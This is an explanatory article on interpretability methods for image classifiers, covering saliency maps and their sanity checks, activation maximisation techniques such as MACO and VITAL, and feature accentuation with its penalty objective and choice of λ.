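# What the features of vision models respond to: explanations by feature accentuation and generative models

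## What do these methods explain that a saliency map does not?

A vision model is a computer program that turns an image into numbers, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Engineers choose its architecture, but training on labelled photographs produces the detectors inside it, and nobody writes down what each one responds to. Researchers can find out in broadly two ways. They can mark the places in a photograph that influenced a detector's response, which gives a heatmap called a saliency map or attribution map. Or they can make or alter an image until the response changes, and look at what has appeared in it. Feature visualisation builds such an image from noise, feature accentuation exaggerates what a detector picks up in a real photograph, and several newer methods use a generative model to produce the image.

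### Layers, units and features

The model receives an image x as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear rule to them, often replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and a neuron is the element that produces one of them. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, and the grid of activations from one filter is a channel. The literature uses "unit" for a single neuron or a single channel, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes*. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which a final step turns into a probability.

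What a model has learned need not sit in one unit. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), the paper that introduced the accentuation method, therefore defines a feature as a vector v, that is, a direction, in the activation space of a layer l. If f_l(x) stands for the list of activations that image x produces in that layer, the feature detector is

f_v(x) = f_l(x) · v

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding up the products. Suppose a layer has three neurons and a photograph produces the activations (2, 0, 3). With v = (0, 0, 1), the detector returns 3, the activation of the third neuron alone. With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), it returns 3.6, and the feature is a mixture of two neurons. A vector with a single 1 in the last layer picks out a class logit, and a vector with equal entries at every position of one channel picks out that channel. A procedure that can excite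 f_v for any v therefore works for single neurons, mixtures of neurons, class logits and channels.

### Where and what

A saliency map is a local explanation, which concerns the model's response to one image. It shows where in the image the response comes from, but not what the model recognised there. Visualisations from noise show what a detector responds to, but they are global explanations, which concern its behaviour across many images. Geirhos and colleagues describe them as attempts to explain a unit's general sensitivity. Discussions of these methods often conflate the difference between where and what with the difference between local and global. Switching from a heatmap to a visualisation changes both, so it still doesn't explain what the model recognised in a particular photograph, which is what one wants to know when the model has misclassified it.

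*Feature Accentuation* illustrates the gap with a photograph of an iguana that excites several class logits in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A heatmap for each logit highlights the regions that mattered to it. When these regions overlap, the heatmaps do not show why the same patch of skin should count towards two different animals. A visualisation generated from noise shows a prototype for each class, but the viewer has to guess which part of the iguana resembles, for example, a generic terrapin pattern. Accentuation starts from the photograph and changes it to raise the chosen logit, while keeping its activations in an inner layer of the model close to those of the original. Repeating this for each class lets the viewer see which details of the iguana changed and what they changed into.

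Researchers can make heatmaps more specific by comparing classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" A map for the second question concentrates on the evidence that distinguishes the two breeds, which indirectly helps narrow down the features the model responded to. But colour, texture and outline occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted patch of fur doesn't show which of them influenced the prediction.

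### How a saliency map works, and how far to trust it

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. After the model processes an image, the software picks one class score S and works backwards through the model to calculate, for each pixel value, how much S would change if that value rose slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write this as E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A colour image has three values at each position, so a common method, described in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), adds the absolute derivatives of the three colour channels.

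A gradient saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input, so a pixel with value zero can be the brightest point on the map even though it adds nothing to the score. Other methods try to fix this and related faults. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser, smoother map. Occlusion methods cover part of the image and record how far the score falls.

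For some years researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether the maps depended on the model at all. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. In the second, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in both tests cannot explain anything the model learned.

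Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change in the weight test even when every weight was random, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, also produced output that looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A heatmap that traces a bird's outline can therefore look right to a person even if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

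Critics have since questioned these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version that uses images with several objects. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that randomising a network from the top layer down leaves some activation statistics almost unchanged, so a clean map should still partly resemble the original, while a noisy map can score well because of its noise.

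*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the weight test on three networks with 565 images, and its results suggest that passing it is only weak evidence that a map highlights the pixels that matter to the model's output. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the rank correlation between gradient maps from the trained and randomised models was −0.003, which is about as sensitive to the weights as a map can be. Yet in the paper's main comparison on the same network, the plain gradient scored worst on all three measures of whether removing the highlighted pixels lowers the model's output.

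A saliency method that succeeds on one model also does not reliably succeed on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks. They ranked the methods by how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The rankings on different networks had a mean correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box on practically every image with one transformer, but on 55% of images with another, compared with 61% for a random point. For the gradient and Grad-CAM families, they also used a stricter measure, the share of a map's total intensity that fell on the object itself. This share was at most 60%, compared with 18% for a random map. However, a model may well be using the background, in which case a map that highlights the background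 is correct.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, avoided that problem by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring how the score changed in detectors of AI-made photographs. Twelve of 17 maps beat a random map on photographs with a local AI edit, and eight did on fully generated ones. None did with an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. The researchers warn that beating a random map is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

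Saliency methods are still in use, but they need to be checked on each model. One advantage is speed. *Playing the network backward* reports 0.02 seconds per image for a gradient map on one graphics processor, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient and activation maps for rapid inspection and debugging. Another advantage is that a gradient map is computed on the image the model actually received, whereas researchers who use a method that alters the image must also show that the model processes the altered version in a comparable way.

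### Real photographs as the rival

Dataset examples show what a detector responds to without synthesising anything. To find them, one runs a large collection of photographs through the model, records f_v(x) for each, and looks at those with the highest values. They are the natural alternative to every method that makes or edits images. Finding them takes little more computation than a pass through the collection, and they cannot contain artefacts of the search used to synthesise an image. *Feature Accentuation* cites earlier research in which dataset examples helped people understand networks better than visualisations from noise did.

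The images that activate a unit most strongly may not reveal which property it responds to, because photographs combine many properties. Suppose the top nine images for a unit all show a yellow taxi on a wet street at night. The unit may respond to the colour, the shape of a car, the lit roof sign or the reflections on the asphalt. Looking at more images helps only if some show these properties separately, such as a yellow raincoat or a black taxi in sunshine. We can test the colour directly by editing an image to make the taxi blue, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the activation falls.

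Dataset examples can also fail to explain why a unit responds to a particular photograph. A unit may respond strongly to two unrelated things, while its top examples all show only one of them. Those examples don't explain the unit's response to a photograph of the other. *Feature Accentuation* describes such an example as "not sufficiently local".

### Keeping a synthetic image natural

Methods that alter images need a constraint to keep the results looking like ordinary pictures, because an unconstrained search tends to find noise-like patterns that activate the detector but mean nothing to a person. Accentuation gets this constraint from the model under study, while many other methods get it from a diffusion model.

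A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, engineers add random noise to pictures, in amounts ranging from a trace to complete static, and adjust the network until it predicts the added noise well. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until a clean image remains. A text prompt steers this process through an encoder, which turns the words into vectors. The network receives these vectors along with the noisy image at each step, and its predictions shift towards pictures whose captions resembled the prompt. Programs commonly strengthen the effect by computing the prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. To edit a photograph, a program can add noise only part of the way and remove it under a new prompt, which preserves the broad layout.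 The result looks natural because of what the diffusion model learned from its own training images, which the classifier under study may never have processed.

### Faithfulness, realism and usefulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes on the inputs in question. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful saliency map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Faithfulness is hard to measure because the usual deletion tests give different answers depending on how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class.

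A picture can look realistic to people and still mislead them about what a model responds to. Suppose a classifier's score for "crab" depends on the sand around the animal. A lifelike picture of a crab on a beach may produce a high score, and a viewer will attribute the score to the claws. *Feature Accentuation* includes the same caution about its own images, and adds that exposing such a spurious feature may require moving further from the original photograph than the method's constraint allows.

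Usefulness is a separate aim. An explanation is useful if people can do something with it, such as predict how the detector will respond to a new image. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help people do this. Elisha and colleagues complain that work on explanation often leaves unclear which of these aims it serves. This matters because a method can look better than others, or even do better with users, without any evidence that it matches the model.

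Even a faithful accentuation is a local explanation, because it concerns only one detector and one seed image, the photograph from which the edit starts. *Feature Accentuation* reports that different seeds give markedly different results for the same neuron, whereas the search from noise mostly ends in similar pictures. That variety is informative only if someone compares the results. For example, the paper labels one neuron a knot neuron. A single accentuated photograph of a knotted rope could not show whether the neuron responds to knots or to rope. Comparing accentuated photographs of a necktie, a pretzel and an unknotted coil of rope for the same neuron would begin to show which it is.

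## How is an image built from noise to excite a chosen feature?

Activation maximisation can start from an image filled with random values. A program then repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the response of the chosen detector f_v(x). The network's trained weights stay fixed.

### The basic procedure

1. Choose the target, for example one neuron, one channel or one class logit.
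2. Fill the image x with random pixel values.
3. Run x through the network and work backwards to obtain the gradient ∂f_v(x)/∂x.
4. Replace x with x + η · ∂f_v(x)/∂x, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the response stops growing much.

A gradient saliency map displays the numbers from step 3 as a picture. Activation maximisation uses them as instructions for changing the image.

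The technique and its name date from 2009. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for the image that most excites a unit h among all images of a fixed length ρ, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Without such a limit, a weighted sum has no maximum, because doubling every pixel doubles the response. They therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average length of the training images. The networks were small by present standards and processed 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel pieces of natural photographs. The researchers were surprised that most of the nine random starts they tried for each unit led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 pixel pieces, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they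 thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew.

Eight years later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the method to every channel of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Maximising a neuron at one position produces one small pattern, while maximising a whole channel produces an image that repeats the pattern wherever it fits. For a class, one can maximise either the logit or the final probability, and they found that logits gave better pictures. A class's probability can rise without any new evidence for it, because the logits of other classes fall. If there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98. Olah and colleagues add that the step that converts logits to probabilities may simply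 be harder to optimise through.

### Why the plain version gives noise

Consider a unit that does nothing but add up weighted pixel values, r = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. Now shift every input by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term of the sum rises by |w_i|/255, so the response rises by

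150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Nobody can see this change. Getting the same effect from a small part of the picture would require altering a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by half the brightness range (1,200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 6.0). The change has this large an effect because all the tiny shifts push the response the same way. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01 and each shift went up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel and the response would typically move by only 0.015.

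The gradient supplies the coordinated directions that the example needs. Erhan and colleagues point out that for a linear unit like this one, the best image of a given length is a copy of the weights. A deep network is not linear, but over a small step it behaves almost linearly, with the gradient in place of the weights. Neighbouring entries of that gradient need not be similar, so the search fills the image with high-frequency patterns, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

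Olah and colleagues report that in a deep network, some of what the neuron detects appears if the search runs long enough, but noise dominates the image. They relate this noise to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The network's architecture is part of the cause. Many layers move their filter two or more pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under more filter positions than others, and this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The researchers say they do not fully understand the other causes.

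### Remedies up to 2017

Most of the notable papers of these years proposed a constraint to reduce the noise. The direct approach was to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly after every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties because the images from earlier versions were hard to recognise. Such penalties rule out rapid changes from pixel to pixel, including the edges of real objects. Researchers could also restrict the search to the outputs of a generative model, but then they could not tell how much of the picture came from that model.

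Random transformations instead shift, scale and rotate the image by a small random amount before each step, so a pattern helps only if it excites the target at many slightly different positions, sizes and angles. This rules out patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid. In the linear example, moving the image sideways by one pixel pairs each shifted value with its neighbour's weight. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, nearly all of the gain of 5.9 disappears. An ear or a curve still excites its detector after such a shift because it looks much the same. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

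The other main tool was the Fourier parameterisation. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and orientations. Each wave has a magnitude (the strength of its stripes) and a phase (their position). Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, and narrow ones carry the fine detail. The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that the search changes the broad ones more readily. It also separates the colour channels, whose values rise and fall together in photographs.

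The rescaling only changes the path the search takes, and therefore which of many good solutions it reaches first. Every image remains reachable, and the best image stays the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the rescaling merely speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images. It did seem to reduce the noise when all other constraints were switched off.

The combination worked well on GoogLeNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short summary of the same research, describes how the images progress through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, and then parts of objects.

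### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

The same recipe failed on later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make an image for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes and averaged the images' wave magnitudes. The images had far more energy in the narrow waves than photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train most of these classifiers. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG. Favouring broad waves was evidently not enough, because the narrow ones returned during the search.

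Their method, MACO, turns the preference into a fixed rule. It writes each wave as r · e^{iφ}, where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. It fixes r at the wave's average magnitude across ImageNet photographs, so the search can change only φ. This choice is based on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The rule excludes every image whose mix of broad and fine detail differs from an average photograph's, and it removes the need to tune a penalty.

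The search can still arrange the permitted fine detail into meaningless patterns, so MACO keeps two random alterations. Each step cuts out a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, enlarges it, and adds random noise of up to ±0.1 to every pixel. With the crops, a pattern must excite the feature at several sizes and positions, and the noise drowns out patterns as faint as the one in the linear example. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the target logit rose from about 5 to 8.2. When they removed the noise as well, it rose to 11.7. The images also moved further from real photographs on both of the distance measures described below, so each constraint lowers the activation but makes the image more natural.

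MACO also produces a transparency map by averaging the gradients it already computes over the whole search. The map fades out regions where the gradients were small, hiding areas that contributed little to the response.

Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per network with images from the Fourier method. The plausibility distance in the table measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses features computed by a separate network to compare a whole set of images with a set of photographs, and it is zero for identical sets. Six other classifiers also labeled the images, and the last column gives the lowest and highest share that any of them assigned to the intended class.

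| Network | Plausibility distance, MACO / Fourier (lower is better) | FID, MACO / Fourier (lower is better) | Recognised by other classifiers, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 230.7 / 250.3 | 64–96% / 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 241.7 / 257.8 | 48–84% / 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 312.7 / 318.2 | 82–97% / 20–64% |

The gain is large in the last column but small in FID (2% on ResNetV2). All three measures require photographs of a named class for comparison, so they apply only to class outputs and cannot be used for images of inner units. Images also score better when they resemble ordinary pictures of the class. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature, and that it would then score worse on their measures.

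### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL uses much more information from real photographs than MACO, which takes only a single set of average magnitudes. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe that earlier methods tend to cover the image with copies of one motif, since every additional copy raises the response. Instead of maximising the activation, their program collects reference images, usually 50, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. The references are random training photographs of the class or, for an inner neuron, the patches of training photographs that excite it most.

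To see how the matching works, suppose a channel has four positions and its sorted activations, averaged over the reference images, are 0, 0, 1 and 5. The synthetic image repeats the motif everywhere and gives 4, 6, 5 and 3. The program pairs the values by rank, so the position with 6 receives the target 5, the position with 5 receives the target 1, and the other two receive 0. It then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between activations and targets, which keeps one copy of the motif and removes the rest. This rules out repetition that real images do not show, as well as colours and textures that push activations outside their usual range. It also limits how much the image's activations in the layers before the target can differ from those of photographs, which is a concern with any synthetic image.

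Matching alone would copy whatever the reference patches have in common. If a neuron detects beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, grass will appear in the picture. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies every activation by its relevance to the target before matching. It computes relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target neuron and divides its response among the neurons of each earlier layer according to how much they contributed. The channels that respond to grass contribute little to the beak neuron, so their relevance is near zero.

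The results on automatic measures are much better than MACO's. The table gives the share of class images that the network under study classified correctly, the FID, and the share classified correctly by CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Görgün and colleagues appear to have computed the FID on each network's own features, so FIDs can be compared only within a row.

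| Network | Own accuracy, VITAL / MACO | FID, VITAL / MACO | CLIP accuracy, VITAL / MACO / real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% / 29.4% | 58.8 / 360.7 | 66.6% / 12.9% / 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% / 9.2% | 0.27 / 1.80 | 58.7% / 9.3% / 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97% / 66.1% | 3.9 / 62.6 | 63.5% / 7.2% / 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% / 44.3% | 126.3 / 947.0 | 68.2% / 3.9% / 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% / 24.9% | 147.3 / 2,318.9 | 56.0% / 17.5% / 65.8% |

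ResNet50 recognised all the images that DeepInversion, an older method, made for it, and their FID of 35.8 was better than VITAL's. But CLIP recognised only 29.9% of them. MACO's low figures need some caution, because the scores evidently depend heavily on the networks and settings, which differ between studies. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2, whereas here ResNet50 recognised 29.4% of the MACO images made for ResNet50 itself.

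A more serious reservation is that a class image may show features that the class output does not use. For classes, the main comparison matches activations without relevance weights, and its objective omits the class score, so only the choice of photographs determines whether the picture shows a tiger or a candle. The tiger picture shows the features that tiger photographs excite in the network, whether or not the tiger output uses them. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weights for "agaric", a class of mushroom, the picture showed little more than the cap and its colour. They describe a trade-off between a picture that people find easy to interpret and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

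In another experiment, they mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the references for ResNet50. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the network's own accuracy, shown in the first column of the table, stayed at 99.9%, so little can be detected from that column.

The evidence on inner neurons is more informative because relevance links the picture to the target there. For 90 neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activation from synthetic images with that from the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. Their AUC score is the chance that a random synthetic image excites the neuron more than a random photograph from this set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images excited the neurons about as strongly as these photographs did, while images from the Fourier method and MACO usually excited them less, even though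 both methods are designed to maximise activation.

VITAL still fails on complicated scenes. Its matching ignores where in the image an activation occurs, so a picture can contain all the parts of a Persian cat in an impossible arrangement. On ViT-L-32, its images of some classes, such as scorpion, were unrecognisable.

### Units that respond to several things

A well-made image can also mislead by showing only some of what a feature responds to. One unit of GoogLeNet responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Gradient ascent moves towards a nearby local maximum of the unit's activation and stops there, so an image that has begun to resemble a cat usually ends up looking more like one. Starting again from different noise often leads to the same maximum, as Erhan and colleagues found with their small networks. Someone who sees only the cat will wrongly expect the unit not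 to respond to cars.

Olah and colleagues generate several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. For each image they compute a Gram matrix G, whose entry G_ij multiplies the activations of channels i and j at every position and adds up the products. The matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, so two images that differ only in layout have similar matrices. The diversity term is

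C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for matrices that are proportional to each other. The program maximises C together with the activation.

For one unit, the plain search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the search was pushed to produce images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved the other way, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, and it tends to blend alternatives, such as footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, that a person would want in separate pictures.

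Real images can help separate a channel's different meanings. Before 2017, researchers had tried starting the search from varied photographs, or grouping the training images by their activations and making one picture per group. Görgün and colleagues also use grouping in VITAL, dividing a channel's patches into clusters and using each cluster as a separate set of references. For one channel of ResNet50, this produced a burrito and a dog's body, and for another, a mattress and a racing car. A third produced a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bulbul, which is a songbird. The method can find only meanings that occur in the image collection, and somebody has to choose the number of clusters.

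### Images that inhibit a unit

The same program can search for the image that lowers a unit's response most, by stepping against the gradient. This image may not show the opposite of what the unit detects. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined the photographs that most excited and most inhibited features of InceptionV1. In the first layer, the two sets had the same patterns with the colours reversed, such as orange above black in one and black above orange in the other. In late layers, the two sets seemed unrelated.

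Much of this happens because the network sets negative numbers to zero, so the next layer receives the same zero whether the unit computed −1 or −50. Training therefore doesn't push the network to make the most negative value meaningful. Inhibition matters when it cancels excitation, for example by keeping a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They estimate the contribution of each activation in an earlier layer by multiplying it by the gradient of f_v with respect to that activation. They then add up the positive and negative contributions separately. A photograph with totals of +8 and −8 gives a response near zero, as a blank wall does, but only the photograph inhibits the unit. For a unit that detects curves of one orientation, some tense photographs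 contained such a curve in one place and a curve of an opposing orientation in another. The researchers then synthesised separate images for the positive and negative parts, using MACO's fixed magnitudes.

The method has a problem in deeper layers, where its inventors found that the same photographs were tense for many different features. This would be expected if the network stores more features than it has neurons, because unrelated features would then share neurons and the network would need negative weights to cancel the interference. In that case, a tense image may contain nothing related to the chosen feature.

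### Directions as targets

If a neuron responds to both burritos and dogs, another direction in the same layer may separate the two. Activation maximisation works unchanged for any direction v, though choosing which directions to visualise is harder. Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also visualised random directions, and the images often looked meaningful, though less often than those for single neurons.

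CRAFT, a method that both Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues use, derives the directions from the data. It puts the activations of many image patches in a table, with one row per patch and one column per neuron, and approximates each row as a sum of a few shared directions in non-negative amounts. A public website, the *LENS Project*, shows MACO images for the ten most important of these directions in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet50, next to crops of real photographs that excite them. For espresso, they include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup, which the site labels a bias. VITAL's pictures of the five leading directions for "rabbit" show a face, an ear, fur, grass and a surface. In both classes, at least one direction belongs to the surroundings, which could be easy to miss in a picture of the class as a whole.

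Sparse autoencoders are a newer source of directions. They are small networks that learn to reconstruct one layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps most of those numbers at zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to force distinct, interpretable features out of a dense representation. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute a list of activations for each, and the autoencoder is trained on these lists, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Activation maximisation can target any number in the autoencoder's longer list, since each depends on the pixels through differentiable steps. On a random starting image, most of these numbers and their gradients are zero, so the search has to use the value from before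 the autoencoder sets it to zero.

Researchers usually interpret such features by looking at the patches of real images where the activation is highest. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this can be misleading in a transformer, because attention layers mix information from the whole image into every patch, so the patch where a feature is active need not contain what activated it. They traced the activations of features in CLIP's vision transformer back to the input patches that caused them, which were frequently in a different place from the activation. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face. Inserting the traced patches into images restored or suppressed the activation more effectively than inserting the patches with the highest activation.

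Published measurements for synthetic images cover less of the transformer. Fel and colleagues show MACO pictures of channels in four blocks of FlexiViT, but report scores only for class outputs. Görgün and colleagues ran their activation test on inner neurons in ResNet50, a convolutional network.

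## How does feature accentuation show what a feature responds to in a photograph?

Feature accentuation is activation maximisation that starts from a photograph and adds a penalty for moving too far from it. Hamblin, Fel, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez introduced the method in *Feature Accentuation* and released their code as Faccent, a library that extends Lucent, an older feature visualisation library.

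### Why a photograph as the starting point is not enough

Without the right constraint, a search that starts from a photograph fails in one of two ways. If it can change the image freely, unnatural patterns spread across the whole image, as in the pictures that Google's DeepDream made popular in 2015. These patterns reveal little about the photograph because most of them were never in it.

If the program instead limits how far the pixel values may move, the response rises but the image looks the same. In the linear example from the previous section, changing all 150,528 pixel values by an invisible 1/255 raised the response about as much as changing 1,200 of them by a visible 0.5. The usual distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, which is √150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.5 for the invisible change and √1,200 × 0.5 ≈ 17.3 for the visible one. The search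 produces the invisible change because the visible one uses eleven times as much of the permitted distance for almost the same gain.

Some earlier researchers got around this by using adversarially trained models, which are less affected by invisible changes because they are trained on images altered to fool them. Others used a separate generative model to guide the search. Neither approach is ideal for understanding an ordinary classifier, because an adversarially trained model is a different model and a generative model adds its own content. *Feature Accentuation* claims to be the first work to get convincing edits from ordinary models without a generative model.

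### The objective

The program looks for the image that maximises the following quantity:

z* = arg max over z of f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ · ‖f_l(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_l(τ(x₀))‖

- x₀ is the seed image.
- z describes the current image as a sum of waves, as in the Fourier parameterisation, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. At the start, z describes x₀ exactly.
- τ is a random transformation, mainly a crop that the program enlarges to the model's input size.
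- f_v is the feature detector, and f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) is its response to the transformed image.
- f_l gives the activations in layer l. In this formula l is the layer where the program measures the penalty, which usually comes well before the feature's own layer.
- ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, so the second term measures how far the activations of the edited image have moved from those of the seed.
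- λ sets how much each unit of that distance costs.

At every step, the program draws 16 random transformations and applies each one to both the edited image and the seed. It averages the objective over the 16 pairs and changes z a little in the direction that raises the average.

Both images need the same crop so that the penalty measures only the edit. If the crop of the edited image showed an iguana's head and the crop of the seed showed its tail, their activations would differ greatly even with no pixels changed, and the search would alter the head to look more like a tail. With identical crops, the distance is zero for an unchanged image.

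To see what λ does, suppose one edit sharpens the scales on the iguana's back, raising the feature's response by 4 and moving the layer's activations by a distance of 10. A second edit covers the whole picture with scales, raising the response by 5 and moving the activations by 40. With λ = 0.1, the first edit scores higher, with 4 − 1 = 3 against 5 − 4 = 1. With λ = 0.01, the penalty hardly matters and the second edit scores higher, with 4.6 against 3.9. With λ = 1, both edits score below zero, so leaving the photograph unchanged is best.

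The researchers typically ran the search for 100 steps. They warn that a step size suited to starting from noise may be too large when starting from a photograph, because the image can move far from the photograph in the first few steps and never return.

### Choosing λ

At very small values of λ, the result looks just like an accentuation without a penalty, and at very large values it looks just like the seed. Changing λ changes the picture only between these extremes, in what the researchers call the sensitive region. They found that this region can be located without inspecting images by using the distance in the penalty layer, which stops changing at the same extremes as the picture. One can therefore measure the distance at a very small and a very large λ, then search for a λ that gives a distance between the two.

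To test whether this search is necessary for every photograph, they accentuated 50 random images towards each image's second-highest logit in InceptionV1 and in VGG11, another image classifier, with λ ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. The sensitive region differed between the two networks but varied much less from image to image, so for many purposes it is enough to set λ once for a given model and penalty layer.

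This still leaves a choice of λ within the region. When the researchers compared penalty layers and image parameterisations, they made each accentuation at six values of λ, from 0.05 to 10, and kept the one that looked most natural. That is reasonable for comparing picture quality, but the most natural picture may not best show what the model responds to.

### Choosing the layer of the penalty

The penalty can apply to the pixels or to any layer of the model. A penalty on the pixels produces faint patterns over the whole image. A penalty on an early layer leaves the background mostly unchanged and concentrates the changes on the details that already activate the feature. A penalty on a very deep layer allows hallucinated shapes to reappear.

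*Feature Accentuation* uses three grey images to show that pixel distance can fail to match how different images look to people. One has a uniform brightness of 100, another has a uniform brightness of 102, and the third alternates between 100 and 102 in thin stripes. If each has 10,000 pixels, the distance between the two plain images is √(10,000 × 2²) = 200. The striped image differs from either plain one at only half its pixels, so its distance from each is about 141. It is therefore closer to each plain image than the plain images are to each other, yet it looks the most different to a person, because we notice faint edges far more readily than a slight difference in overall brightness.

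A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour returns zero everywhere on both plain images, so the distance between them is zero. It returns 2 or −2 almost everywhere on the striped image, which puts that image about 200 away from each plain one. The early layers of a vision model behave similarly, since many of their filters detect edges, so a penalty on differences in their activations penalizes faint patterns heavily. When the researchers mapped the differences between seed and accentuation, the background changes had a visible pattern under the pixel penalty and were smooth under the early-layer penalty.

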